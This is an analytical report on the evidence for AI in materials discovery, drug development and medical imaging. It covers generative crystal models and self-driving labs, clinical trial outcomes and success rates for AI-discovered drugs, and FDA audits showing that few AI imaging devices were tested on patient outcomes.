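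Of the 17 targets the A-Lab didn't make, 11 had reactions that were too slow under its conditions. When people reground two of these samples and heated them to higher temperatures, the targets formed. Three other failures probably came from errors in the calculations. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, for example, produced LaMnO₃ instead, a well-known compound that DFT wrongly places 120 meV per atom above the hull. Across all the targets, Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between calculated stability and success. They had chosen only targets on or near the hull, so the calculations may still be useful for ruling out hopeless candidates, but small differences in calculated energy are little help in deciding which compound to try first.

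### Crystals generated to order

Unlike GNoME, which filters a list of candidates, MatterGen produces crystals directly. It is a diffusion model, like RFdiffusion for proteins, and refines a random unit cell by adjusting its elements, their positions and the cell's shape. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) trained it on 607,683 calculated structures, then trained it further to aim for chosen properties, such as strong magnetism.

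About 75% of the crystals MatterGen generated were within 100 meV per atom of the convex hull, which Zeni and colleagues count as stable, but only 3% were below it. About 61% were new compared with a large reference collection. MatterGen also reproduced more than 2,000 experimentally verified structures that weren't in its training data, which is good evidence that it can generate crystals chemists can make.

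For a laboratory test, the team requested crystals with particular values of the bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression. They tried to make four and succeeded with one, TaCr₂O₆. Its measured bulk modulus was 169 GPa, within 20% of the target. Zeni and colleagues acknowledged that its tantalum and chromium atoms were disordered.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that the sample matched a compound first reported in 1971. Other chemists published its structure in 1972, with equal numbers of tantalum and chromium atoms sharing the same positions. The compound was in MatterGen's reference collection, and the training data contained three artificially ordered versions of it.

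Juelsholt fitted the published X-ray data again, starting from the 1972 structure and allowing for some leftover chromium oxide. The new fit was considerably better than the original, which had assumed that the atoms don't vibrate. That assumption is impossible and distorts the estimate of how much of each element is present. In the new fit, tantalum occupies about 43% of the shared positions, which is closer to the known compound's 50% than to the 33% that MatterGen predicted. Juelsholt cautions that the 43% figure could also be off, because the details of the instrument are missing.

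Tantalum and chromium oxides form a continuous series of mixtures, so anyone can name a new ratio. MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆ would therefore not count as a discovery just because nobody had reported that exact formula before. An unusual property could make a particular ratio worth discovering, but the known compound, at 181 GPa, resists compression better than TaCr₂O₆.

Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing. The paper's subtitle says that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", which is more than one example can support. Juelsholt looked for other previously reported compounds among MatterGen's published predictions and found only some iron-based oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had already said were probably ordered versions of disordered crystals.

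### The older method as a baseline

Chemists have long found new compounds by replacing one element in a known crystal with a similar one. For example, replacing the calcium in calcium titanate (CaTiO₃) with strontium gives strontium titanate (SrTiO₃). *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) automated this method, called ion exchange, using statistics on which elements replace each other in measured crystals. It compared the method with four generative models and with placing random elements in known structures. Szymanski also led the A-Lab study.

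Each method supplied 500 crystals not in the Materials Project. DFT calculations then showed how many were on the hull, a stricter test than the 100 meV allowance for MatterGen. In a second round, a fast machine-learning model called CHGNet first removed candidates it predicted to be unstable.

| Method | Stable | Stable after filtering | New structure type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random elements in known structures | 1.4% | 7.6% | 0% |
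| Ion exchange | 9.2% | 15.2% | 0% |
| MatterGen | 3.0% | 3.8 to 8.8% | 7.2% |
| CDVAE | 1.8% | 3.8 to 8.8% | 8.2% |
| CrystaLLM | 2.4% | 17.0% | 1.0% |
| FTCP | 2.0% | 22.4% | 1.8% |

Without the filter, ion exchange produced new stable crystals about three times as often as the best generative model. Szymanski and Bartel retrained MatterGen on a smaller dataset to make the comparison fair. Training it on more data raised its rate to 5.4%, still well below that of ion exchange. With the filter, two of the generative models beat ion exchange.

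The generative models were also the only methods that proposed new types of structure, since the other two always start from known ones. But none of these new structures was stable.

They did better when the aim was a particular property. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, and it determines which colours of light a material absorbs. When Szymanski and Bartel aimed for a band gap near 3 eV, 61% of FTCP's crystals came within 0.5 eV of the target, compared with 37% for ion exchange. But only 3% of FTCP's crystals were stable, compared with 15% for ion exchange. For very high resistance to compression, the best method was to generate random crystals and filter them with a learned model. Such materials are rare, so FTCP had few examples to train on.

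Zeni and colleagues made a similar comparison with MatterGen, using a learned filter for every method. Substitution did about as well or better on combinations of three or four elements, and MatterGen did better on combinations of five, with far fewer attempts. Generative models therefore seem to have a real advantage, but only on certain tasks. Both comparisons are based on stability calculated by DFT at absolute zero, so they don't show which method finds more crystals that chemists can make.

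The filter may be AI's clearest contribution in these tests. It more than doubled the success rate for some methods and works with both the old approach and the new ones.

### From compounds to useful materials

Most claims about useful materials are still predictions. Merchant and colleagues identified 528 promising lithium-ion conductors among GNoME's crystals, 25 times as many as an earlier study. A good conductor could replace the flammable liquid in today's batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri doubt that these candidates will work, because many contain elements such as tellurium or iodine, which let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltage.

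MatterGen has generated candidates for magnets that avoid elements with risky supply chains, but their reported magnetic strengths are calculated rather than measured. *Diffusion–Model–Driven Discovery of Ferroelectrics for Photocurrent Applications* describes how researchers used MatterGen to generate 12,800 candidates for materials that turn light into current, then screened them. The paper notes that the model becomes unreliable for unit cells with more than 20 atoms and for compound classes that are rare in its training data.

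Even a correct prediction can fail to produce a useful material. Jakob and colleagues describe a computational search that identified LiMoN₂ as a promising superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance. The researchers who ran the search later found that the real compound is disordered, which removes the predicted benefit.

Work on solar cells has got further, but there AI improved the process for making the cells rather than finding a new material. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of laboratories that choose and run their own experiments, describes a system called SPINBOT that varied ten settings in the preparation of cells made from perovskites, a well-known family of crystals. It reached efficiencies above 23%, measured in a working device. It is also hard to say how much such tools help companies develop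 products, because the best-known study of AI in a materials company has been disowned by its author's university.

### Predicting what chemists can make

Calculated stability is a weak guide to whether chemists can make a compound, so researchers have started to train models to predict this property, called synthesizability. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) applied such a model to 554,054 GNoME crystals. Most compounds that chemists have made are oxides, and GNoME contains about as many new oxides as new phosphides, but phosphides dominated the crystals that the model rated as synthesizable. Only experiments can show whether phosphides are a neglected opportunity or the model is biased towards them.

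The researchers found that experimenters had recently made 17 of GNoME's structures, and take this as support for their model. But 17 successes are weak evidence of its accuracy without a record of failed attempts. Chemists seldom publish those, which is why the A-Lab's list of failures is valuable. The model also can't handle compounds in which different elements share positions, which could rule out most of GNoME's list.

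*Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), a review, recommends using classifiers like the one from Jakob and colleagues to sort predicted crystals before anyone tries to make them. Researchers could then treat a doubtful crystal with caution, run a more computationally demanding simulation of its disorder, or recognise it as a variant of a known compound. The review also describes generative models that produce disordered crystals directly. Such methods might remove many of the false discoveries, but they need data on disorder, which Jakob and colleagues note is scarce outside the ICSD.

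### Automated laboratories since the A-Lab

Automation can shorten the laboratory work that remains after a material is predicted. One system in the review of self-driving laboratories can make and measure an estimated 216 thin-film solar devices in a working day. Such speed often depends on public infrastructure. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* attributes the A-Lab's speed partly to the data systems and supercomputers of the national laboratory that houses it.

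However, each of these laboratories does only a small range of experiments. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* that narrow scope, equipment that doesn't work together and reliance on rules written by people have limited the impact of the first generation of self-driving laboratories. The A-Lab, for example, could not regrind and reheat a sample. When people did this routine step by hand, they successfully made two of the materials that the A-Lab had failed to make.

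Some developers are starting to use more general AI to plan laboratory work. AutoLabs, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is an AI agent that translates a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot and checks its own work for errors. It still needs expert supervision, according to *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

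## Clinical trials of AI-discovered drugs

A laboratory can test a predicted crystal in a few days, but testing a new drug takes years of trials in people, and most candidates fail. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November 2026, reports that no drug discovered or designed with AI has full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The closest is the psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which the FDA is reviewing. The clearest benefit to patients so far has come from baricitinib, an older drug that researchers identified as a possible COVID-19 treatment through an AI-assisted search.

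### Where AI enters drug discovery

Most drugs work by binding to a target, usually a protein, and changing what it does. Daphne Koller, the founder of the AI drug company insitro, divides drug R&D into three tasks: linking the disease to a biological mechanism, finding a drug that acts on the mechanism, and matching the drug to the right patients (summarised in Shaywitz, 2026, *AI in Drug R&D*).

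For the first task, many companies use a knowledge graph, a database of links drawn from published papers and experiments, such as "protein A activates protein B" or "gene C is overactive in disease D". A model then estimates which missing links are likely to be real. If it predicts a link between a protein and a disease, the protein becomes a possible target.

For the second task, a screening model scores existing molecules by how well they should bind to the target, while a generative model proposes new ones. A pill's active ingredient must also dissolve, get through the gut wall, survive the liver and reach the right tissue without poisoning the patient. Other models predict these properties from measurements of earlier molecules, so chemists can drop a bad candidate before making it. Shaywitz notes that public databases list more than a million molecules with some biological activity,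 but only thousands of drugs are on the market.

The third task includes repurposing, or finding a new use for an existing drug. This can save years because doctors already know the drug's doses and side effects.

Most of the clinical record concerns the use of AI to design molecules. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes programmes at small drug companies where the research firm IQVIA had verified that AI played a part. The largest share used AI to design a molecule, usually against a target that biologists already knew. A smaller share used it to find the target, and only a handful did both.

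### The disputed label

There is no agreed test for calling a drug "AI-discovered". Andrew Radin, who runs the drug company Aria Pharmaceuticals, complained to Drug Discovery News that the term AI "just almost has become meaningless." Radin pointed out that the AI toolbox includes logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that anyone can run in Excel. The best-known candidates differ widely in what the software contributed:

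| Drug and condition | What AI or simulation contributed | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baricitinib, COVID-19 | Suggested a new use for an existing drug | FDA approval for this use since 2022 |
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped design a molecule for a known target | Under review in the US and Europe |
| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 |
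| GB-0895, severe asthma | Improved an antibody for a known target | Phase 3 |
| Ulotaront, schizophrenia | Picked out the molecule from its effects on mouse behaviour | Failed phase 3 in schizophrenia in 2023 |
| REC-994, malformed brain blood vessels | Suggested a new use for an existing molecule | Dropped in 2025 after phase 2 |
| BEN-2293, eczema | Helped choose the target | Failed phase 2 in 2023 |
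| VRG50635, the nerve disease ALS | Identified the target | Did not get past an early trial |
| SGR-2921, leukaemia | Physics simulation helped design the molecule | Halted in phase 1 in 2025 |

Which company can claim the first phase 3 trial also depends on what counts as an AI-discovered drug. Insilico Medicine (2026) describes its phase 3 trial of rentosertib, which began in September, as the world's first for a drug driven by generative AI. But Generate Biomedicines had started giving patients GB-0895 in phase 3 that January, and says it "optimized" the antibody using AI. Two phase 3 trials of ulotaront had already finished, although its developers used AI to analyse behaviour rather than to generate molecules.

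### Baricitinib and COVID-19

Baricitinib is a pill for rheumatoid arthritis that chemists developed without AI. In January 2020 researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used their knowledge graph to look for approved drugs that might work against the new coronavirus. They focused on AAK1, an enzyme that helps viruses enter cells. The graph contained 378 molecules that block AAK1, of which 47 were approved drugs and six blocked it strongly. Several of the six were cancer drugs with serious side effects, so the researchers proposed baricitinib, which people tolerate better, in *The Lancet* on 4 February 2020.

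A trial called COV-BARRIER then randomly assigned 1,525 hospital patients to baricitinib or a placebo, on top of usual care. It missed its main goal of keeping patients from getting worse, but 8% of those on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13% on placebo. A surprising result in a secondary measure can easily be luck, so it was important to have evidence from the much larger British RECOVERY trial. Among its 8,156 patients, 12.4% of those assigned to baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13.6% of those on usual care alone, or about one fewer death for every 80 patients treated. Most patients in RECOVERY were already taking a steroid, which also saves lives. When the RECOVERY researchers combined nine trials with nearly 12,000 patients, baricitinib and similar drugs reduced deaths by about a fifth. The FDA approved baricitinib for certain hospital patients with COVID-19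 in May 2022.

This benefit is in survival, the outcome that matters most, but it is less clear how much credit AI deserves. The search began with AAK1, but BenevolentAI's researchers pointed out that baricitinib also calms the immune system. That is probably why it works, since steroids and the arthritis drug tocilizumab also lower COVID-19 deaths by reducing inflammation. Doctors were soon testing close relatives of baricitinib, such as tofacitinib, so someone might well have tried baricitinib without AI. Even so, a head start of a few months could save many lives in a pandemic.

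### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on signals between immune cells. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by using physics simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. The Japanese company Takeda bought the drug for $4 billion.

Takeda has completed three phase 3 trials of zasocitinib in adults with moderate to severe psoriasis. The first two, with 693 and 1,108 patients, compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. After 16 weeks, skin was completely clear in 33.4% and 25.2% of patients on zasocitinib, about 1% on placebo, and 2.9% and 4.3% on apremilast, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026).

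The third trial was a harder test because it compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, an approved pill that blocks the same enzyme. Campbell (2026) reports in *EADV 2026* that the trial randomly assigned 606 adults to one of the two drugs. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of the zasocitinib group had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% of the deucravacitinib group. Patients can see and feel this benefit themselves, and in the first two trials, those on zasocitinib also reported less itching and a better quality of life than those on placebo.

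The FDA has given zasocitinib a priority review, with a decision due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Approval looks likely on these results, but it would be a weaker milestone for AI than headlines may suggest, partly because much of the software was physics simulation. Even Peter Tummino, head of research and development at Nimbus, rejects the label "first AI-approved drug" for a molecule that dates from 2020, in remarks to the trade publication PharmaVoice quoted by AIAIAI.FYI.

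Software helped Nimbus find zasocitinib, a better molecule for a proven target. Deucravacitinib had already shown that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis, so zasocitinib is also not evidence that software can find new biology. A better molecule still matters to patients, but other companies are close behind. The American company Alumis reports that more than 40% of patients in its own trials had clear skin after 24 weeks on its TYK2 pill. That figure is hard to compare with Takeda's because Alumis treated patients for longer.

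### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a better test of AI because Insilico used AI both to find the target and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how a predictive model identified the protein TNIK as a target and generative models designed a molecule to block it. Going from the target to a candidate ready for safety studies took about 18 months. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers found the drug safe enough to continue testing.

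The phase 2a trial divided 71 patients at 21 sites in China into four groups of about 18. Three groups took different doses and the fourth took a placebo, and all patients could stay on their usual medicines. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rare side effects. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks it had risen by 98.4 mL on the top dose and fallen by 20.3 mL on placebo.

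Patients with this disease typically lose around 200 mL a year without treatment, so a difference of 119 mL in three months would be very large if it were real, but the groups were tiny. In the trial's report in *Nature Medicine*, the 95% confidence interval for the change was 10.9 to 185.9 mL on the top dose and −116.1 to 75.6 mL on placebo. Combining the two gives an interval for the difference of roughly −11 to 248 mL, which just includes zero. The best of three doses is also more likely than the others to have benefited from luck, although the higher doses did better, as one would expect from a drug that works.

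Earlier drugs for this disease are a reason for caution. Ziritaxestat also seemed to halt the loss of lung capacity in a 12-week trial with 23 patients. Its developers then began phase 3 testing in about 1,300 patients, but stopped in 2021 because the drug wasn't helping.

Rentosertib's phase 3 trial should settle the matter. It will compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The main measure is the yearly fall in lung capacity, which is a surrogate outcome, but the researchers will also record how long it takes for patients' disease to worsen. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results.

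### Two other phase 3 programmes

GB-0895 is an antibody for severe asthma that patients would inject only twice a year. It blocks TSLP, a signalling protein that an approved asthma drug already targets. Generate Biomedicines says AI helped make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body. Two phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people, should have results in late 2028 or early 2029. As with zasocitinib, success would show that AI can help improve a drug for an already proven target.

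Moderna and Merck use AI to tailor a cancer treatment to each patient. Software compares the tumour's DNA with the patient's healthy DNA and selects up to 34 mutations that the immune system might recognise. Moderna makes a dose of RNA that prompts the immune system to attack cells with those mutations, and the patient takes it with Merck's existing drug Keytruda. A phase 3 trial in patients who had had melanoma surgically removed met its goals of delaying the cancer's return and its spread to distant organs.

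*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes this as perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but says it concerns decisions about individual patients more than drug development as a whole. The trial compared the full treatment with Keytruda alone, so it can't separate the software's contribution from that of the RNA. Separating them would require giving some patients a version with mutations selected by a simpler rule. Some kind of software is probably essential to the treatment, though, because it would be hard to choose mutations by hand for thousands of patients.

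### Antibiotics

Antibiotic discovery suits machine learning because a laboratory can cheaply test whether a molecule stops bacteria from growing. In 2020 researchers at MIT trained a model on 2,335 molecules they had tested on the gut bacterium *E. coli*, then used it to score about 6,000 compounds from a library of existing drugs and drug candidates. They tested 99 of the highest-scoring compounds, and 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with only two of the 63 lowest-scoring ones. One hit, an abandoned diabetes compound they named halicin, cured mice infected with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resisted every standard antibiotic.

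In 2025 a team from the same laboratory used generative models to design more than 36 million candidate compounds instead of searching a library. They had 24 made, and seven killed bacteria selectively. In mice, one reduced gonorrhoea infections and another reduced skin infections with the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA.

These are good results for the confirmation stage, and they have a better baseline than most work in this field. But nobody had publicly reported a human trial of any of these molecules by the end of 2025, more than five years after the halicin paper. Part of the reason is economic. Hospitals keep new antibiotics in reserve to slow resistance, so sales are low, and better molecules would not change that. Achaogen went bankrupt in 2019, less than a year after the FDA approved its new antibiotic.

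### Drugs that failed

About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so some AI-discovered drugs can be expected to fail. The reasons they fail are still informative.

Ulotaront got the furthest in clinical trials. In a phase 2 trial of 245 schizophrenia patients, symptom scores fell by 17.2 points on the drug and 9.7 on placebo. In the first of two phase 3 trials, patients on placebo improved by 19.3 points, about as much as those on the drug. The second phase 3 trial also failed. Sumitomo, the drug's developer, blamed an unusually high placebo response (MedCity News, 2023). That may be partly right, since placebo responses often spoil psychiatric trials, but one would also expect these results if the drug's real effect were small.

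BEN-2293 was an eczema ointment from BenevolentAI, the company that made the baricitinib suggestion. It was meant to reduce itching and inflammation by blocking a family of receptors that respond to nerve growth signals. In a trial of 91 patients, it was safe but reduced neither symptom more than a placebo did. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the company cut 180 jobs after the result in April 2023.

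Verge Genomics' ALS drug, VRG50635, never got past an early trial, and *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists it among the field's high-profile setbacks. The company had looked for the drug's target in tissue from patients instead of relying on animals. This seems a sensible approach, since animals are notoriously poor models of the disease.

Recursion found REC-994 by using software to analyse microscope images of cells. The team disabled a gene whose loss causes cerebral cavernous malformations, clusters of fragile blood vessels in the brain, and searched for compounds that made the cells look healthy again. In a phase 2 trial with 62 patients, the drug was safe, and after a year the higher dose appeared to be shrinking the lesions on brain scans. Longer follow-up didn't confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

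Schrödinger halted its phase 1 trial of SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths. The trial was in people with acute myeloid leukaemia whose earlier treatments had failed. Similar physics software from Schrödinger contributed to both SGR-2921, one of the most dangerous molecules in the table, and zasocitinib, the most successful. However, doctors accept much greater risks when treating leukaemia than psoriasis, the disease zasocitinib targets.

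Some companies dropped drugs for less clear reasons. Exscientia and Sumitomo abandoned DSP-1181, often described as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, even though it was safe in phase 1. The review *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Exscientia later ended work on a cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of its type would have little effect.

### Success rates by phase

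Individual cases can't show whether AI-discovered drugs do better than others. The most cited figures come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), a study by employees of Boston Consulting Group and a research foundation. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and identified 75 molecules that had entered human trials since 2015. By the end of 2023, 24 of these had completed phase 1, 21 of them successfully (88%), and ten had completed phase 2, four of them successfully (40%).

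The phase 2 figure is almost uninformative by itself because it comes from only ten drugs. Four succeeded, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74%. Ten drugs with an ordinary 29% chance of success each would produce at least four successes about a third of the time. Researchers would need results from about 140 drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 29% and 40%.

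The phase 1 figure is harder to attribute to chance. Its confidence interval runs from 68% to 97%, while *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, a summary of the study, puts the historical rate between 40% and 65%. If the true rate were 65%, 24 drugs would do at least this well only about 1% of the time. But estimates of the historical rate vary. The FDA says about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, and at that rate the chance of such a result would be about 4%.

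Even if the difference isn't luck, it may not come from AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by the chemist Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI companies work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The study also counts repurposed drugs, which dominated the AI pipeline before 2020 and have an advantage in safety trials because people have already taken them safely. A fair comparison would match each AI-discovered drug with a conventional one of the same type, for the same disease and with an equally familiar target.

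*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies apply the "AI-discovered" label inconsistently and that many of the outcomes come from their own announcements. The study left out drugs that large pharmaceutical companies discovered with AI on their own. It also counted a drug as unsuccessful when a company dropped it for business reasons. If two of the six phase 2 failures were business decisions, for example, excluding them would raise the success rate from 40% to 50%. But companies have an incentive to cite business reasons when they drop a disappointing drug, so excluding all such cases would inflate the rate.

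IQVIA's 2026 analysis addresses some of these problems by counting only programmes where it could verify that AI was involved, and comparing them with other programmes at companies of similar size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in phase 1, which Roland calls a substantial advantage. Their phase 2 success rate was about the same as the comparison group's, and too few had finished phase 3 to judge. Roland warns that the sample is relatively small, but doesn't give the number of programmes or the comparison group's phase 1 rate, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The 75% rate is lower than the 88% from 2023, but the two analyses cover different companies and years, so this doesn't necessarily mean that AI-discovered drugs are getting worse.

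Both analyses fit the conclusion of *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* that AI makes molecules with good drug properties but doesn't yet reduce the risk that the biological idea behind a drug is wrong. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, by checking whether it is safe and stays in the body long enough. Phase 2 mostly tests the biology, because even a well-designed molecule fails if blocking its target doesn't help patients. The investment data firm PitchBook suggests instead that the phase 1 results may reflect better choice of targets, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. That seems unlikely, since better targets should mainly improve phase 2 results.

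### The overall chance of approval

A drug reaches the market only if it passes every phase, so its overall chance is the product of the success rates for each phase. The industry group BIO calculated average rates for 2011 to 2020, which are the baseline here. No group of AI-discovered drugs has a usable record in phase 3 or at the FDA yet, so the other columns use BIO's averages for those steps. The last column also assumes an average phase 2 rate, because IQVIA found no difference in that phase.

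| Step | Industry average | AI, counts from 2023 | AI, IQVIA 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | 52% | 88% | 75% |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 40% | 29% (assumed) |
| Phase 3 | 58% | 58% (assumed) | 58% (assumed) |
| Regulatory review | 91% | 91% (assumed) | 91% (assumed) |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 11% |

The common claim that AI has doubled a drug's chances of success comes from the figures in the middle column. PitchBook estimates the same rise, from about 8% to 18%. Santoro (2026), who writes about the economics of the drug industry, reports that Boston Consulting Group's own estimate is a rise from 5–10% to 9–18%. But uncertainty in the phase 2 rate alone means the 18% could be anywhere from 6% to 34%, and the low end is below the industry average. The more recent figures suggest a much smaller gain.

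Multiplying the rates also assumes that the extra drugs that pass phase 1 will do as well in phase 2 as the rest. If AI were only getting weak drugs through the safety trials, those drugs would fail later and lower the phase 2 success rate. Roland points out that this hasn't happened, which is some evidence that the phase 1 gain is real.

A gain in phase 1 is still worth less than the same proportional gain in phase 2. Santoro gives average trial costs of $4 million for phase 1, $13 million for phase 2, and $20 million or often far more for phase 3. Suppose 100 drugs enter phase 1 and succeed at the industry's average rates. The trials cost about $1.38 billion and produce about eight approved drugs, or $175 million each. Raising the phase 1 rate to 88% increases approvals to 13, but many of the extra drugs fail in phase 2, so the cost per approval only falls to about $154 million. Raising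 the phase 2 rate by the same proportion instead, from 29% to 49%, also produces 13 approvals, but at about $120 million each. These estimates use the $20 million figure for phase 3 and leave out the costs of discovery and capital, but including the higher costs would still leave an improvement in phase 2 worth more.

Bender, Shaywitz and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their own model in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2026. They called the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", although venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. They argue that most of the effort goes into finding molecules that bind because that is where the data are. Koller notes that about a quarter of drug-target pairings in development in 2024 involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Better tools for designing molecules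 may simply add more drugs for the same targets.

These results mostly reflect older tools. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, before AlphaFold2 was publicly available, and most drugs with phase 2 results by 2023 must have been designed around then or earlier. Today's models are much better at designing molecules, but few of the molecules they designed have entered trials. The success rate could therefore rise above 40%, but there is less reason to expect a big improvement, because better molecules mainly help with the part of the process where AI-discovered drugs already do well.

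The best-supported advantage of AI is speed before trials begin. Insilico took 12 to 18 months to go from starting a project to choosing a candidate for 22 drugs, according to figures cited by BioSpace. The usual time is two and a half to four years according to the same figures, or four to six according to Santoro, so the saving is between one year and nearly five. Patients would get a successful drug that much earlier, but the trials would still take years.

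## Trials and regulatory audits of AI medical imaging devices

Most AI software that reads medical scans can reach American hospitals without any trial in patients, whereas a drug must succeed in clinical trials before a company can sell it. Such software is also far more common than AI-discovered drugs. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) counts every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, 78% of which were in radiology. A few devices have much better evidence than the rest, including one that Swedish researchers tested in a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women.

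### What imaging devices do

Most of these devices take in a scan and return a mark, a score or a measurement. Detection software circles a suspicious spot, and a radiologist decides whether it could be a tumour. Triage software sorts scans by urgency or risk, for example by alerting the stroke team when a brain scan seems to show a blocked artery. Measurement software does tasks people would otherwise do by hand, such as outlining an organ to calculate its volume.

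Some software takes over part of a doctor's judgement. European breast screening normally uses double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of the two. One radiologist with AI did about as well as two radiologists and gave fewer false alarms. Other programmes have kept both radiologists and added AI as a third reader.

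The most autonomous device is a system for diabetic eye disease, which gives a result without a specialist looking at the image. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that in a trial of 900 people with diabetes, the system correctly identified 87.2% of those with the eye disease and 90.7% of those without it. The system is a borderline case of a narrow tool because nobody checks its reading, although a doctor still decides on the treatment.

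### What FDA clearance requires

Most AI devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, but not that it benefits patients.

Suppose a company gets clearance for a program that marks lung nodules after testing it on 200 stored scans. Six years later, a second company gets its AI program cleared by showing that it marks nodules about as well as the first, and a third company then does the same by comparing its own program with the second. All three programs reach the market without any of the companies having to find out whether patients live longer when doctors use them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that a third of the AI devices cleared through such comparisons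 originate from devices without AI.

The FDA has two routes stricter than 510(k). De Novo review is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires clinical evidence. Of the 691 AI devices that Lin and colleagues examined, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

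There are reasons for this leniency. A doctor usually checks the output, which limits the harm a poor tool can do. Software also changes quickly, so the version in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. But the leniency means that clearance is not evidence of benefit.

### What the audits found

Abulibdeh and colleagues used a program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries for the 1,357 devices, then looked up those trials and any papers reporting their results. Only 34 devices (2.5%) had a registered trial. Twelve had results posted in the registry, 12 had a peer-reviewed paper, and three had a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome, such as death or serious illness.

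Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and nearly three-quarters of the trials had fewer than 500 participants. In 28, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate outcome. Radiology had 1,059 devices but only three trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe all 34 trials as prospective, meaning researchers planned the test before collecting the data, but they also list four as retrospective.

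Lin and colleagues read the FDA's decision summaries for 691 devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Nearly half of the summaries did not state a study design. Among the 368 that did, six reported data from a randomised trial. Lin and colleagues report this as 1.6%, which is the share of those 368 summaries; the share of all 691 devices is 0.9%. Three summaries reported patient outcomes.

Most of the summaries that described how the data were collected relied on retrospective data. In a retrospective test of scan-reading software, researchers run it on stored scans with known diagnoses. This can show that the software recognises tumours, but not how radiologists will respond when it marks a spot they had dismissed or does not mark one they were unsure of.

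A third audit was somewhat more favourable. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reports that 505 of 903 devices (56%) had some kind of clinical performance study when they were cleared. Such studies can be small and need not measure any effect on patients.

Few devices have caused known harm. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports of problems, including 30 injuries and one death, for 36 of the 691 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices, mostly because of software faults. These rates are lower than for non-AI devices cleared through 510(k). However, the reporting system records breakdowns more reliably than missed tumours, because the patient and doctor may never learn that the software should have detected the tumour.

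### Trials the first audit missed

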